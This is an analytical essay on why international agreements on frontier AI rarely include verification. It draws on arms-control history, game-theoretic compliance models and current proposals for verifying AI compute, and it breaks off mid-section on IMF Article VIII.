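# International agreements on frontier AI without verification: what they can require and whether they last

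## What counts as an agreement, and what verification means

International agreements on frontier AI are understandings between governments about the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems that companies build on them. The best-known early one is the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union issued at a summit in England in November 2023. More followed at summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and in a separate series of meetings between the United States and China. Their subjects include the testing of new models, warnings about serious accidents and human control over weapons. Most are not legally binding, and hardly any includes an agreed way to check that governments comply. A verification-light agreement is one that relies on the parties' own reports and on what others can observe unaided.

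An agreement can be binding, strong or verifiable without being either of the other two, though arguments about agreements on frontier AI tend to treat the three terms as near-synonyms.

### From treaty to handshake

In the broad sense, an agreement is any understanding in which two or more governments tell each other what they will or will not do. A treaty is an agreement governed by international law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) reserves the word for written agreements between states, whatever their title. The test is whether the parties meant to create legal obligations. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) lists formal signature, ratification at home and registration with the United Nations as the usual signs of that intention. It adds that a significant agreement between states counts as binding unless the parties indicate otherwise,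 so governments that do not want a treaty have to take some care to avoid one. Bahrain failed to avoid one in the 1990s, when the International Court of Justice treated an exchange of letters in its territorial dispute with Qatar as a treaty. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2005) describes such hard cases as rare.

A political commitment is a promise that governments choose not to make legally binding. The classic example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and human rights in Europe, whose parties specified that it was not eligible for registration with the UN. A government that breaks a political commitment owes no reparation and faces no legal claim, but others can still complain, retaliate politically or stop cooperating.

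Many political commitments are joint declarations, texts that several governments issue together and that usually mix promises with statements of belief. The form is loose enough that the title and wording can differ between governments. One declaration of November 2026 appeared as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The French and Dutch versions list "verification" among urgent priorities and the Canadian version does not, a discrepancy that would have to be corrected in a treaty.

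Some declarations state what each side would do anyway, rather than exchange promises. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. The two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but each already had its own reasons to follow it.

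The loosest form of agreement is an oral understanding, which leaders reach in person without signing anything. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that they had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries the Chinese state news agency's version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". The Chinese version is broader and vaguer, and without a common text nobody outside the meeting can say which promise the leaders made. Oral promises can be binding under international law, but a television interview is poor evidence that one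 was made.

### Checking, watching and telling

Verification means agreed procedures by which one party can establish whether another is keeping its commitments. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines it more loosely as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. The definition should include "agreed" because the word separates verification from spying. An intelligence agency may learn a great deal about a foreign laboratory, but the other side never consented to the method, and the agency often cannot show its evidence without revealing how it was obtained.

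People confuse verification with self-reporting, monitoring, transparency and enforcement. A household electricity supply illustrates the differences. If the family reads its own meter and sends in the number, that is self-reporting. If the meter sends the company a reading every half hour, that is monitoring, because the company collects information continuously but nobody has yet judged whether anything is wrong. If the landlord posts every flat's consumption in the hallway, that is transparency, because anyone can look but nobody is responsible for checking. In verification, the contract lets a technician open the cabinet, inspect the seal and compare the dial with the number the family sent. Enforcement is the response if the numbers disagree, such as a fine or disconnection.

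States also monitor one another without asking permission, using satellites and intercepted signals. Arms-control negotiators call these methods national technical means. They work well for monitoring missile silos, but less well for monitoring software.

Self-reporting is the most common substitute for verification in AI policy, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that it does not replace outside oversight. The Board draws comparisons with airlines, which must check passenger lists, and banks, which must check who their customers are. In both cases, someone other than the person making the claim checks it. Neither check includes a punishment, and the same is true of verification between states. Inspectors may establish a breach beyond doubt and still leave each party to decide how to respond.

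### The parts of strength

Abbott and colleagues split the legal strength of an agreement into three properties, each a matter of degree. Obligation, their term for legal bindingness, means that international law governs the promise, so a government may not drop it merely because its preferences have changed. Precision is how exactly the text states what must be done, by whom and by when. Delegation is how far the parties let an outside body interpret the agreement, monitor compliance or settle disputes. At the low end, governments bargain with each other, and at the high end, a court issues rulings they must obey.

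The article deliberately leaves out depth, which is how far an agreement makes parties depart from what they would have done without it. Raustiala puts depth near the centre of his account, alongside legal form and the arrangements for monitoring and penalties, and insists on keeping the three separate. Deep agreements do tend to include enforcement provisions, but an agreement's legal form does not make it deep.

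Two cases in his notes show that a binding agreement can change less than a non-binding one. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 between the United States and Russia was fully binding, but the White House described it as codifying nuclear cuts that both presidents had already announced. The Basel Accord of 1988, on how much capital banks must hold against losses, came from a committee that says its conclusions "were never intended to" have legal force, yet it led regulators in many countries to rewrite their rules.

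An agreement's precision also doesn't determine its depth. Abbott and colleagues give the example of a speed limit of 55 miles per hour on a road where everyone drives at 50. The limit is exact but changes nothing, whereas "drive slowly" might reduce speeds if drivers take it to mean ten miles per hour below normal. Governments that agree to a term as vague as "drive slowly" usually have no court to decide what it means, so they interpret it themselves.

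Binding agreements do not always delegate authority, either. Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of UN-registered agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that about half had no provision for resolving disputes. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is legally binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost nothing. Governments sometimes choose precise terms to avoid delegation. At the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of every offence, because vague ones would have left more for the judges to decide.

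The two articles disagree about whether bindingness comes in degrees. Abbott and colleagues think it does, since escape clauses and verbs like "endeavour" can make an obligation weaker without removing it. Raustiala argues that an accord is either law or not, and that only content and monitoring vary by degree. He also doesn't treat precision as a separate measure, because a more exact rule is not necessarily a better one. The disagreement matters less than it might for frontier AI, because nearly every agreement so far is non-binding under either account. These agreements differ from each other mostly in precision and depth.

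### Three invented clauses

Suppose two governments are drafting an AI agreement and have three sentences on the table:

- "The parties will exchange views on risks."
- "Each party will notify the other within 24 hours of an incident of class X."
- "No party will train a model above a stated amount of computation."

| Clause | Legal bindingness | Precision | Delegation | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
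| Exchange of views | Low as worded | Very low | None | Almost none |
| 24-hour notice | Low as worded | High on timing, low until X has a definition | None | Moderate |
| Computation cap | Low as worded | High, given a number and a counting rule | None | Anything from none to very high |

The bindingness column has the same entry in every row because whether a clause is binding depends mostly on things outside the clause. Any of the three clauses could appear in a treaty or a summit communiqué and require the same thing. The verb is the only hint in the wording, since drafters who don't want treaty law to apply generally write "will" where a treaty would use "shall".

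The promise to exchange views is hard to break, because a single phone call would satisfy it. Verifying it would only require confirming that the officials talked, which both governments already know because they took part. The promise can have some depth, since a meeting is a real change for two governments that have stopped talking, but it does not affect what any laboratory does.

The 24-hour clause is exact only about the time limit. Class X still has to be defined, and in Paris in November 2026 the signatories had only recognised the value of aligning "on incident classification". The clause also needs to specify whether the 24 hours start when the incident happens or when the government hears of it. With no third body to rule on either question, each party decides for itself whether an event qualifies. The clause still has some depth. A government can give notice within a day only if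 its companies report to it faster than that, which probably requires new domestic rules, and it must then tell a rival something embarrassing.

Notifications that arrive are easy to check. When none arrives, it could be that nothing happened, that the government did not know, or that it knew and kept quiet. To tell these apart, a checker would need the laboratories' internal incident logs, with timestamps that nobody could alter afterwards, or employees free to talk. Without these, an incident that stays inside a company's own network will probably not come to light, though one that harms outsiders may.

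The depth of the computation cap depends on where it is set and which country is signing. A cap at ten times what anyone plans to use would constrain nobody. If the cap were below what the next generation of models needs, it would be the deepest commitment in the field for the United States and China, but a country with no frontier developer could sign it without changing anything it does. Raustiala warns that rating a whole agreement as deep or shallow misses this difference, because powerful states can usually shape the terms to their liking and an average doesn't show who is giving something up.

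What a checker must see follows from the arithmetic. The computation in a training run is roughly

*number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of training.*

Under a hypothetical cap of 10²⁷ operations on training a single model, a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 290 days if each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieved 40 per cent of that in practice. A satellite image and an estimate of the power supply might give an outsider a rough count of the chips, but not show whether they spent the year training one model, training several smaller ones or running models for customers. Only the first of these could break the rule, so the checker needs records or measurements from inside the data centre. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of computing power, and its division between training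 and use, among the things that outsiders could verify now or in the near future. It also notes that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction, in which case the checker would have to look there as well.

The rule for what counts towards the cap needs as much care as the cap itself. If the rule excludes further training of a finished model, a developer can stop just under the cap and then continue training the model under another name.

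### The main agreements, November 2023 to November 2026

The US-China entries for May and September 2026 are based on separate announcements by the two governments. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the May announcements, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes the September ones. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, and an incident channel is a standing line for warning of serious AI incidents.

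- November 2023, Bletchley Declaration: joint declaration by governments.
- May 2024, Seoul Declaration: joint declaration by governments.
- May 2024, Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul: voluntary pledges by companies.
- September 2024, Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI: treaty, opened for signature.
- November 2024, Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons: parallel declaration by two leaders.
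- November 2024, International Network of AI Safety Institutes: network of government offices.
- February 2025, Paris AI Action Summit statement: joint declaration by governments.
- February 2026, New Delhi summit declaration: joint declaration by governments.
- May 2026, US-China AI dialogue, Beijing: leaders' understanding.
- September 2026, US-China dialogue and incident channel, Washington: leaders' understanding.
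- 9 November 2026, Paris Call: joint declaration by governments and companies.
- 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi on military AI, Shenzhen: oral understanding.

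## Why states leave verification out

Almost none of the agreements listed above provides for inspectors. A government that distrusts its rival has more reason to ask for inspectors, so distrust, the usual explanation, doesn't account for their absence by itself. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) raise the same puzzle about weapons in general, since a state that wants to prove it isn't arming can let the other side inspect, and inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. They argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it helps an enemy, and that often no level of access does both.

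### Convincing but unsafe

The model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other could respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming in turn, all of which are very expensive. They could avoid that expense with a deal in which the first state would not arm and the second would give it better terms in their dispute.

In every round, the state that might arm decides whether to admit monitors and whether to cheat. A secret programme costs money and may or may not succeed in that round. The monitoring state may fail to notice a programme, but it never sees one that isn't there. Once it detects cheating, the deal collapses and both sides go back to arming or fighting. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the potential cheat will comply if

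*chance of exposure × what the deal saves the two sides ≥ (chance of success × gain from success) − cost of trying.*

Suppose a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each round, success is worth 100, trying costs 2 and the deal saves 20. The expected net gain from trying is then 8, so the chance of exposure must be at least 40 per cent to offset it. Success reveals the programme because the new weapons become public, which accounts for 10 of the 40 percentage points. Monitors must catch at least a third of failed attempts to make up the other 30.

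If spies and satellites can catch that many failed attempts, the two states can make a deal without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise the state that might arm has to let inspectors in, but there is a limit to how much access it can safely give. Inspectors at a weapons plant also learn what else it makes and where it is vulnerable. With enough of this knowledge, the monitoring state would do better to attack, or to win the arms race, than to keep the deal. If access reveals that much while monitors can still catch only a quarter of failed attempts, no level of access will work. The states go on arming, though both would have gained from a deal.

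Without the security risk, a deal is always possible in the model, however great the temptation to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, the victim of cheating finds out immediately and can respond just as it would have without a deal. It therefore loses nothing by signing, and both sides save money until one cheats.

### Iraq and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, and the United States invaded in 2003.

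Spying alone could not have reassured Washington. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. But the sites that inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam to show them. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam's officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior US officials took his obstruction of inspections as evidence that he had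 weapons to hide.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That seems too strong, because a government already trying to overthrow Saddam may have wanted more than his disarmament and might not have accepted a clean report. The tapes and the pattern of refusals better support a narrower claim, that fear of spying drove much of the obstruction.

Both superpowers understood the problem early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also reveal more American secrets. Most of the agreements that followed covered weapons that each side could monitor with national technical means. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had similarly covered battleships, which spies could count.

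The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, is the most informative case because the two governments tried to negotiate it twice. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could evade satellites, so the deal needed inspections. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. In the second round, the Americans asked for access to a single production plant. They also devised a sensor to detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Around the same time, the Soviet leadership concluded that its military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Because both changes happened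 together, it is hard to say whether the sensor would have been enough on its own.

### Two tests for dual-use technology

Most military technology has a civilian counterpart. Later research on arms control has identified two properties of such dual-use technology that affect how severe the trade-off is. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to see more. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors also learn more about things outside the agreement.

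| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear fuel: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology shows why both properties matter. A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States let them in because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials negotiating over inspections worried that the Soviet Union would use them to steal industrial secrets from West Germany's nuclear sector, but they raised no wider military objection.

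A technology can also move from one category to another. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but they agreed on limits in the SALT I talks in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites, while the dual-use research emphasises a change in the missiles. In 1962 American intelligence could already find the main Soviet launch facilities, but space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and pads. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. A similar change could help with AI, because governments can choose to make their facilities easier to tell apart, for example by keeping commercial data centres away from military ones.

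A large data centre is easy to find, but it is hard to tell what it is being used for. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, points out that without special tools, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing. Integration is also high, since the same building may train a model one month and serve banks, hospitals or an intelligence agency the next. An inspector with tools good enough to identify a forbidden training run could probably also see much of this other work.

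Model weights, the numbers that training produces, are hard to verify for two reasons. The same weights can help a company repair its software or an army attack someone else's, and the file does not show which use is intended. Inspecting weights is also riskier than inspecting a missile, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

Inspecting training code would not reliably show whether a model is civilian or military, because the same program can train either. It would also reveal how a developer gets more out of its chips than its rivals do, and an expert might remember the important parts after one reading.

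Chips are therefore the easiest of these to build an agreement around, because inspectors can count them without learning what they compute. The dual-use research gives reasons for pessimism about controls on military AI. It suggests that governments regulate behaviour rather than capabilities, since they can observe the effects of an action without inspecting the system behind it, though only after the damage is done. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes an incident channel that US and Chinese officials discussed in September 2026. The channel is closer to regulating behaviour than to arms control.

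### How ready the methods are

Cryptography may let a checker verify a secret without seeing it, which all of this assumes is impossible. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes methods by which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and proves to another that the result is genuine, without showing the data. There is interest in China too. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua University's website, points out that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights or data. A working version would allow checks on AI without exposing secrets, as the sensor did for missiles.

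*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work between rival governments. A data centre produces cryptographic commitments as it operates. These are short strings of characters that each fix a piece of data without revealing it. The developer later sends the real data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments built and secured together. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results. The commitments could come from confidential computing, a security feature that some leading AI chips already have, or from new devices that record all network traffic. Either way, both sides would have to inspect the hardware and monitor it continuously so that nobody could bypass the system.

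The report finds that many agreements can be verified without speculative technology, and that some, such as those to pool resources for a common goal, can be verified today. Rules on what data centres compute are not yet verifiable, but would be after five years of serious effort. Even then, governments could check detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent. The report also finds that research and policy now can make later agreements cheaper and safer to check.

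The time needed depends on whether the new hardware goes inside or outside the chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware, and each side would also have to convince the other that the features had no hidden purpose.

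Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the job into two parts. A checker has to confirm that declared computing was what the developer claimed, and that there was no undeclared computing on a large scale. They propose six layers of verification, which are largely independent, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them:

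- security features inside AI chips;
- taps on the network between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The last three need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its accomplices carefully. States will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues say the missing pieces include a way to confirm from network traffic that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, small computing clusters that both sides can trust, and secure designs that chip makers adopt in their leading products. Their summary gives no date for any of these.

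That seems to conflict with the estimate of several months, but both can be true, because a device can be ready to install long before anyone knows whether a foreign intelligence service could fool it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a high bar for one task, checking that chips are only running finished models and not secretly training new ones. Its author would be confident that the checks would slow training substantially only if they met at least one of three standards: accounting for more than 95 per cent of the computation, wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, or leaving less than 0.01 per cent of the outgoing data capacity free for hidden messages. The author knows of no prototype that meets any of them.

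Simpler verification methods are much closer to ready. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 overview of a survey that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute first published in 2024, says that inspectors could almost immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips, looking for tampering and installing cameras. It describes chips that report their own location as less promising, because a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret key and fake the signal. Even with perfectly secure hardware, checks on what a model can do would be limited because the tests lag behind the models.

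American and Chinese researchers are now working on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Roughly, these rely on people who examine what a developer does, cryptographic evidence about a computation, and equipment built into the data centre. Before any of them is useful, the two governments would have to turn a general goal such as "safe development" into claims specific enough to check. According to the abstract, which gives no timetable, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and practical arrangements will need more research, testing and engagement with public authorities and industry.

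### Unable or unwilling

Immature technology is a good explanation for why there is no verified limit on training. Nobody can yet show a rival government, reliably and without exposing secrets, what a data centre has been computing. But this does not explain well why simpler checks are so rare. Counting chips needs people and cameras, and protecting whistleblowers needs little new technology, yet hardly any agreement so far does either.

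Governments also do little checking at home, where they don't have to admit a rival's inspectors, and better cryptography would not change much of this. According to Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Chinese regulators have more power and are allowed to inspect training data and algorithms. But independent evaluators have no legal right in either country to continuing access while a model is in training, as The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains.

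Many of the promises, such as those to exchange views, also require too little to need checking. By contrast, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make verification a key part of their draft agreement to halt dangerous AI development. A government that wants to avoid a deep commitment has no reason to pay for ways to check one, and Harack and colleagues warn that without political will, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable.

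Still, the two explanations, that verification methods are immature and that states don't want verification, can overlap. A government may refuse inspections because current methods would expose too much, then accept them once safer ones exist. To outsiders, its refusal looks the same as that of a government that doesn't want any limit on its AI developers.

A state's counter-offers would help show whether it opposes inspection because it fears exposure or because it doesn't want the limit. Suppose one government proposed that both sides declare the chips in their commercial data centres and let inspectors count them. A rival worried about exposure would try to narrow the terms by asking for fewer sites, longer notice or a neutral inspector, as American negotiators began to narrow their own terms in 1986. A rival that rejected every version, including those that revealed almost nothing, would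 more likely be opposed to the limit itself.

Spending is easier to observe. amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also want the US government to speed up the development of verification technology. If a government left verification out only because it lacked the tools, it would have good reason to fund them and to let its rival's experts try to defeat the prototypes. If a prototype withstood those attempts and the next agreement still omitted verification, governments could no longer plausibly blame immature technology.

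## Why a government might keep a promise nobody checks

Some promises need no checking because nobody gains by breaking them. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) gives the examples of rules for bank transfers between countries, emergencies at sea and notifying others of a nuclear accident.

Suppose two governments want a line for warning each other of accidents. One wants it to run between defence ministries and the other between foreign ministries. Each values its preferred line at 3, the other line at 2 and no working line at 0. If they settle on the defence ministries, the government that preferred the foreign ministries could still call the other's foreign ministry, but nobody there would be waiting for the call, so its payoff would drop from 2 to 0. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The parties may bargain hard over which rule to adopt, but afterwards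 neither gains by departing from it alone. Downs notes that a state that has grown more powerful may still break the rule to force a renegotiation.

A procedure for giving warnings is different from a duty to give them. Both governments want the line to work, but a government that has just had an accident may prefer not to disclose it.

Downs expects new institutions to begin with coordination agreements, because mistrust is highest at the start. The early agreements of two Asian groupings, ASEAN and APEC, often consisted of little more than statements of principle and plans for further talks. Agreements on frontier AI are only about three years old, and many look similar.

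### When cheating pays

With other promises, each party would gain by secretly breaking the promise while the others kept it. When nobody inspects, a government's main reason to keep such a promise is the prospect of losing the agreement later, so how much it cares about the future matters a great deal. The model of inspections in the previous section left this out.

Let *c* be what the agreement is worth to a government in each period, and *g* the extra it gets in a period when it cheats. In each period it cheats, the others find out with probability *p*. If they do, the agreement ends and is worth nothing from then on. Let *δ* be the value to the government today of a benefit of 1 in the next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and is higher for a more patient government.

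A government that always complies gets *c* now, *δc* from the next period, *δ²c* from the one after and so on, which adds up to *c/(1 − δ)*. A cheat gets *c + g* now, and with probability *1 − p* it can do the same again next period. Its total is *(c + g)/(1 − δ(1 − p))*. Compliance pays when the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

*g/c ≤ δp/(1 − δ).*

The left side is the temptation as a multiple of what the agreement is worth per period. The right side is the most temptation that the government will resist:

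| | p = 1 (certain detection) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| δ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

If an agreement is worth 10 per period and the temptation to cheat is 20, *g/c* is 2. For a government with a *δ* of 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 100. Cheating is worth only about 55 if others have a 50 per cent chance of catching it, but about 207 if they have a 5 per cent chance. A government with a *δ* of 0.5 would cheat even if it were certain to be caught. Governments discount the future this heavily when they expect to lose office soon or expect new technology to make the agreement irrelevant.

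Nobody can measure *c* or *g* for a real agreement, so the numbers are only an illustration. They also depend on some generous assumptions, including that governments never accuse an honest partner. Suppose instead that an honest government has a 5 per cent chance in each period of losing the agreement to a false alarm. With a *δ* of 0.9 and a *p* of 0.5, the limit falls from 4.5 to about 2.8. If *p* is also 5 per cent, the limit is zero, since cheating no longer makes the agreement more likely to collapse. Downs recommends that governments demand more evidence before they retaliate, but he warns that leaders who do so may be accused of ignoring violations. A higher standard of evidence also makes real cheats more likely to escape retaliation.

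The model also has no penalty beyond the collapse of the agreement. In practice governments can raise the limit by imposing sanctions, withholding a promised loan or breaking off talks on another subject, even if the treaty mentions none of these penalties. Dai notes that the expectation of punishment helped to sustain some US-Soviet arms control agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions.

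The assumption that matters most is that a cheat has nothing left once the agreement ends. Suppose that it keeps a lead worth *w* in every later period. Exposure then costs it only *c − w* per period, and compliance pays when

*g ≤ δp(c − w)/(1 − δ).*

If *c* is 10, *δ* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.5, the government resists a temptation of up to 45 when there is no lasting lead. With a lead worth 8, it resists a temptation of only up to 9, and with a lead worth 10, it resists none, no matter how good detection is. A promise not to train a certain kind of model could have this problem, because a model trained in secret still works after the agreement has collapsed.

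The limit also restricts how deep an agreement can be. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) models two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them by the same amount. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the deal. With a *δ* of 0.95, sustaining a cut of 5 per cent requires a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods. Even a threat to suspend it for ever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. In the model, the countries respond to every violation, however small. If some violations went unnoticed, they could sustain only a smaller cut.

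### What a good record proves

Governments seem to keep most of their treaty promises, including many that carry no penalty. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, note that statistics can't prove this. They ask, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they think it reasonable to assume that states tend to comply, and that most breaches happen because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to do what it promised, or the required changes take time, rather than because a government decided to cheat. They recommend settling disputes about meaning, offering money and technical help, and making each party's conduct more visible. They also argue that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, given what it is meant to protect.

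An agreement can fail even when its members comply with it. The members of the whaling convention fully respected the quotas that its commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Downs and his co-authors disputed this view in a 1996 article that compares treaties to school orchestras. A school board member wants to show that rehearsals waste money, so she counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and at fifteen in a district that has not. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, and she concludes that the cuts did no harm. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose what to promise, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that they promised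 what they would have done anyway.

Several well-known treaties required little that governments would not have done anyway. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, required cuts in launchers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made much deeper cuts, but Downs and colleagues hesitate to count them as deep cooperation, because that would mean comparing the cuts with what the Soviet system would have done without the treaties, and that system had ceased to exist.

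In the 1998 article, Downs reports a more systematic test, which he and two colleagues had presented at a conference the year before. It covered the fifty multilateral environmental agreements in a UN register that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or referred only to non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction or procedure (fines or enforcement under domestic law). The researchers scored each agreement on enforcement and on depth, which they estimated from how far behaviour had changed since signature. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

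Downs himself calls the measure of depth crude. It includes changes that might have happened without the treaty, and it counts the change governments made rather than the change they promised, so part of the correlation may only show that penalties work. Either way, the finding is discouraging for anyone who wants demanding promises without penalties. Penalties also do little to deter a breach that nobody is likely to notice.

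The two sides also disagree about why governments break their promises. Downs and colleagues cite the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization. The European Community subsidised wheat flour and pasta in breach of GATT rules, and few parties, even among those responsible, blamed a misunderstanding. Governments gained politically by giving domestic interest groups the protection they wanted. Downs and colleagues suggest that governments may even have kept the GATT's penalties low on purpose, because they knew they would want to break the rules themselves in a severe recession. Naval powers between the world wars also broke their promises deliberately, secretly building heavier ships than they had announced.

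Ambiguity and incapacity can also be choices. Negotiators sometimes leave a clause vague because they would otherwise have no agreement to announce. A government that lacks inspectors may have decided to spend the money elsewhere, and Downs observes that politicians often find the capacity for oversight once a scandal has upset their voters. He proposes distinguishing accidental from deliberate vagueness by what happens when the text causes trouble. If the vagueness was accidental, the parties should be eager to clarify the text and able to do so fairly easily. If it is vague because they couldn't agree, the same dispute will come back.

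Both sides cite oil tankers as support. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, with little success. Governments then began to require tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. Those who stress management credit transparency, because an inspector can see a tank more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new rules raised both the chance of detection and the penalty, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

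Downs and colleagues argue persuasively that a good record of compliance is little evidence that governments will keep demanding promises. But Chayes and Chayes may well be right about most breaches, because most agreements require little. Downs accepts that joint problem-solving is often the best response to such breaches. He and his co-authors also concede that new technology, changing prices, political change at home and new ideas have done more for cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. For example, American chemical companies lobbied for the Montreal Protocol after they had developed substitutes for the chemicals it restricted, which lowered *g* in the inequality.

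Penalties may weaken a government's own efforts to keep its promise. Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cites some evidence that outside coercion has this effect in contracts between individuals, but it is less clear that governments react in the same way.

### Constraining or selecting

If governments mostly sign agreements to do what they would do anyway, signing should have little effect on their behaviour. The best-known attempt to measure that effect concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, which forbids members that accept it to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports. Members choose when to accept it and can't formally withdraw afterwards. The Fund doesn't directly reward them for accepting or punish them for staying out.

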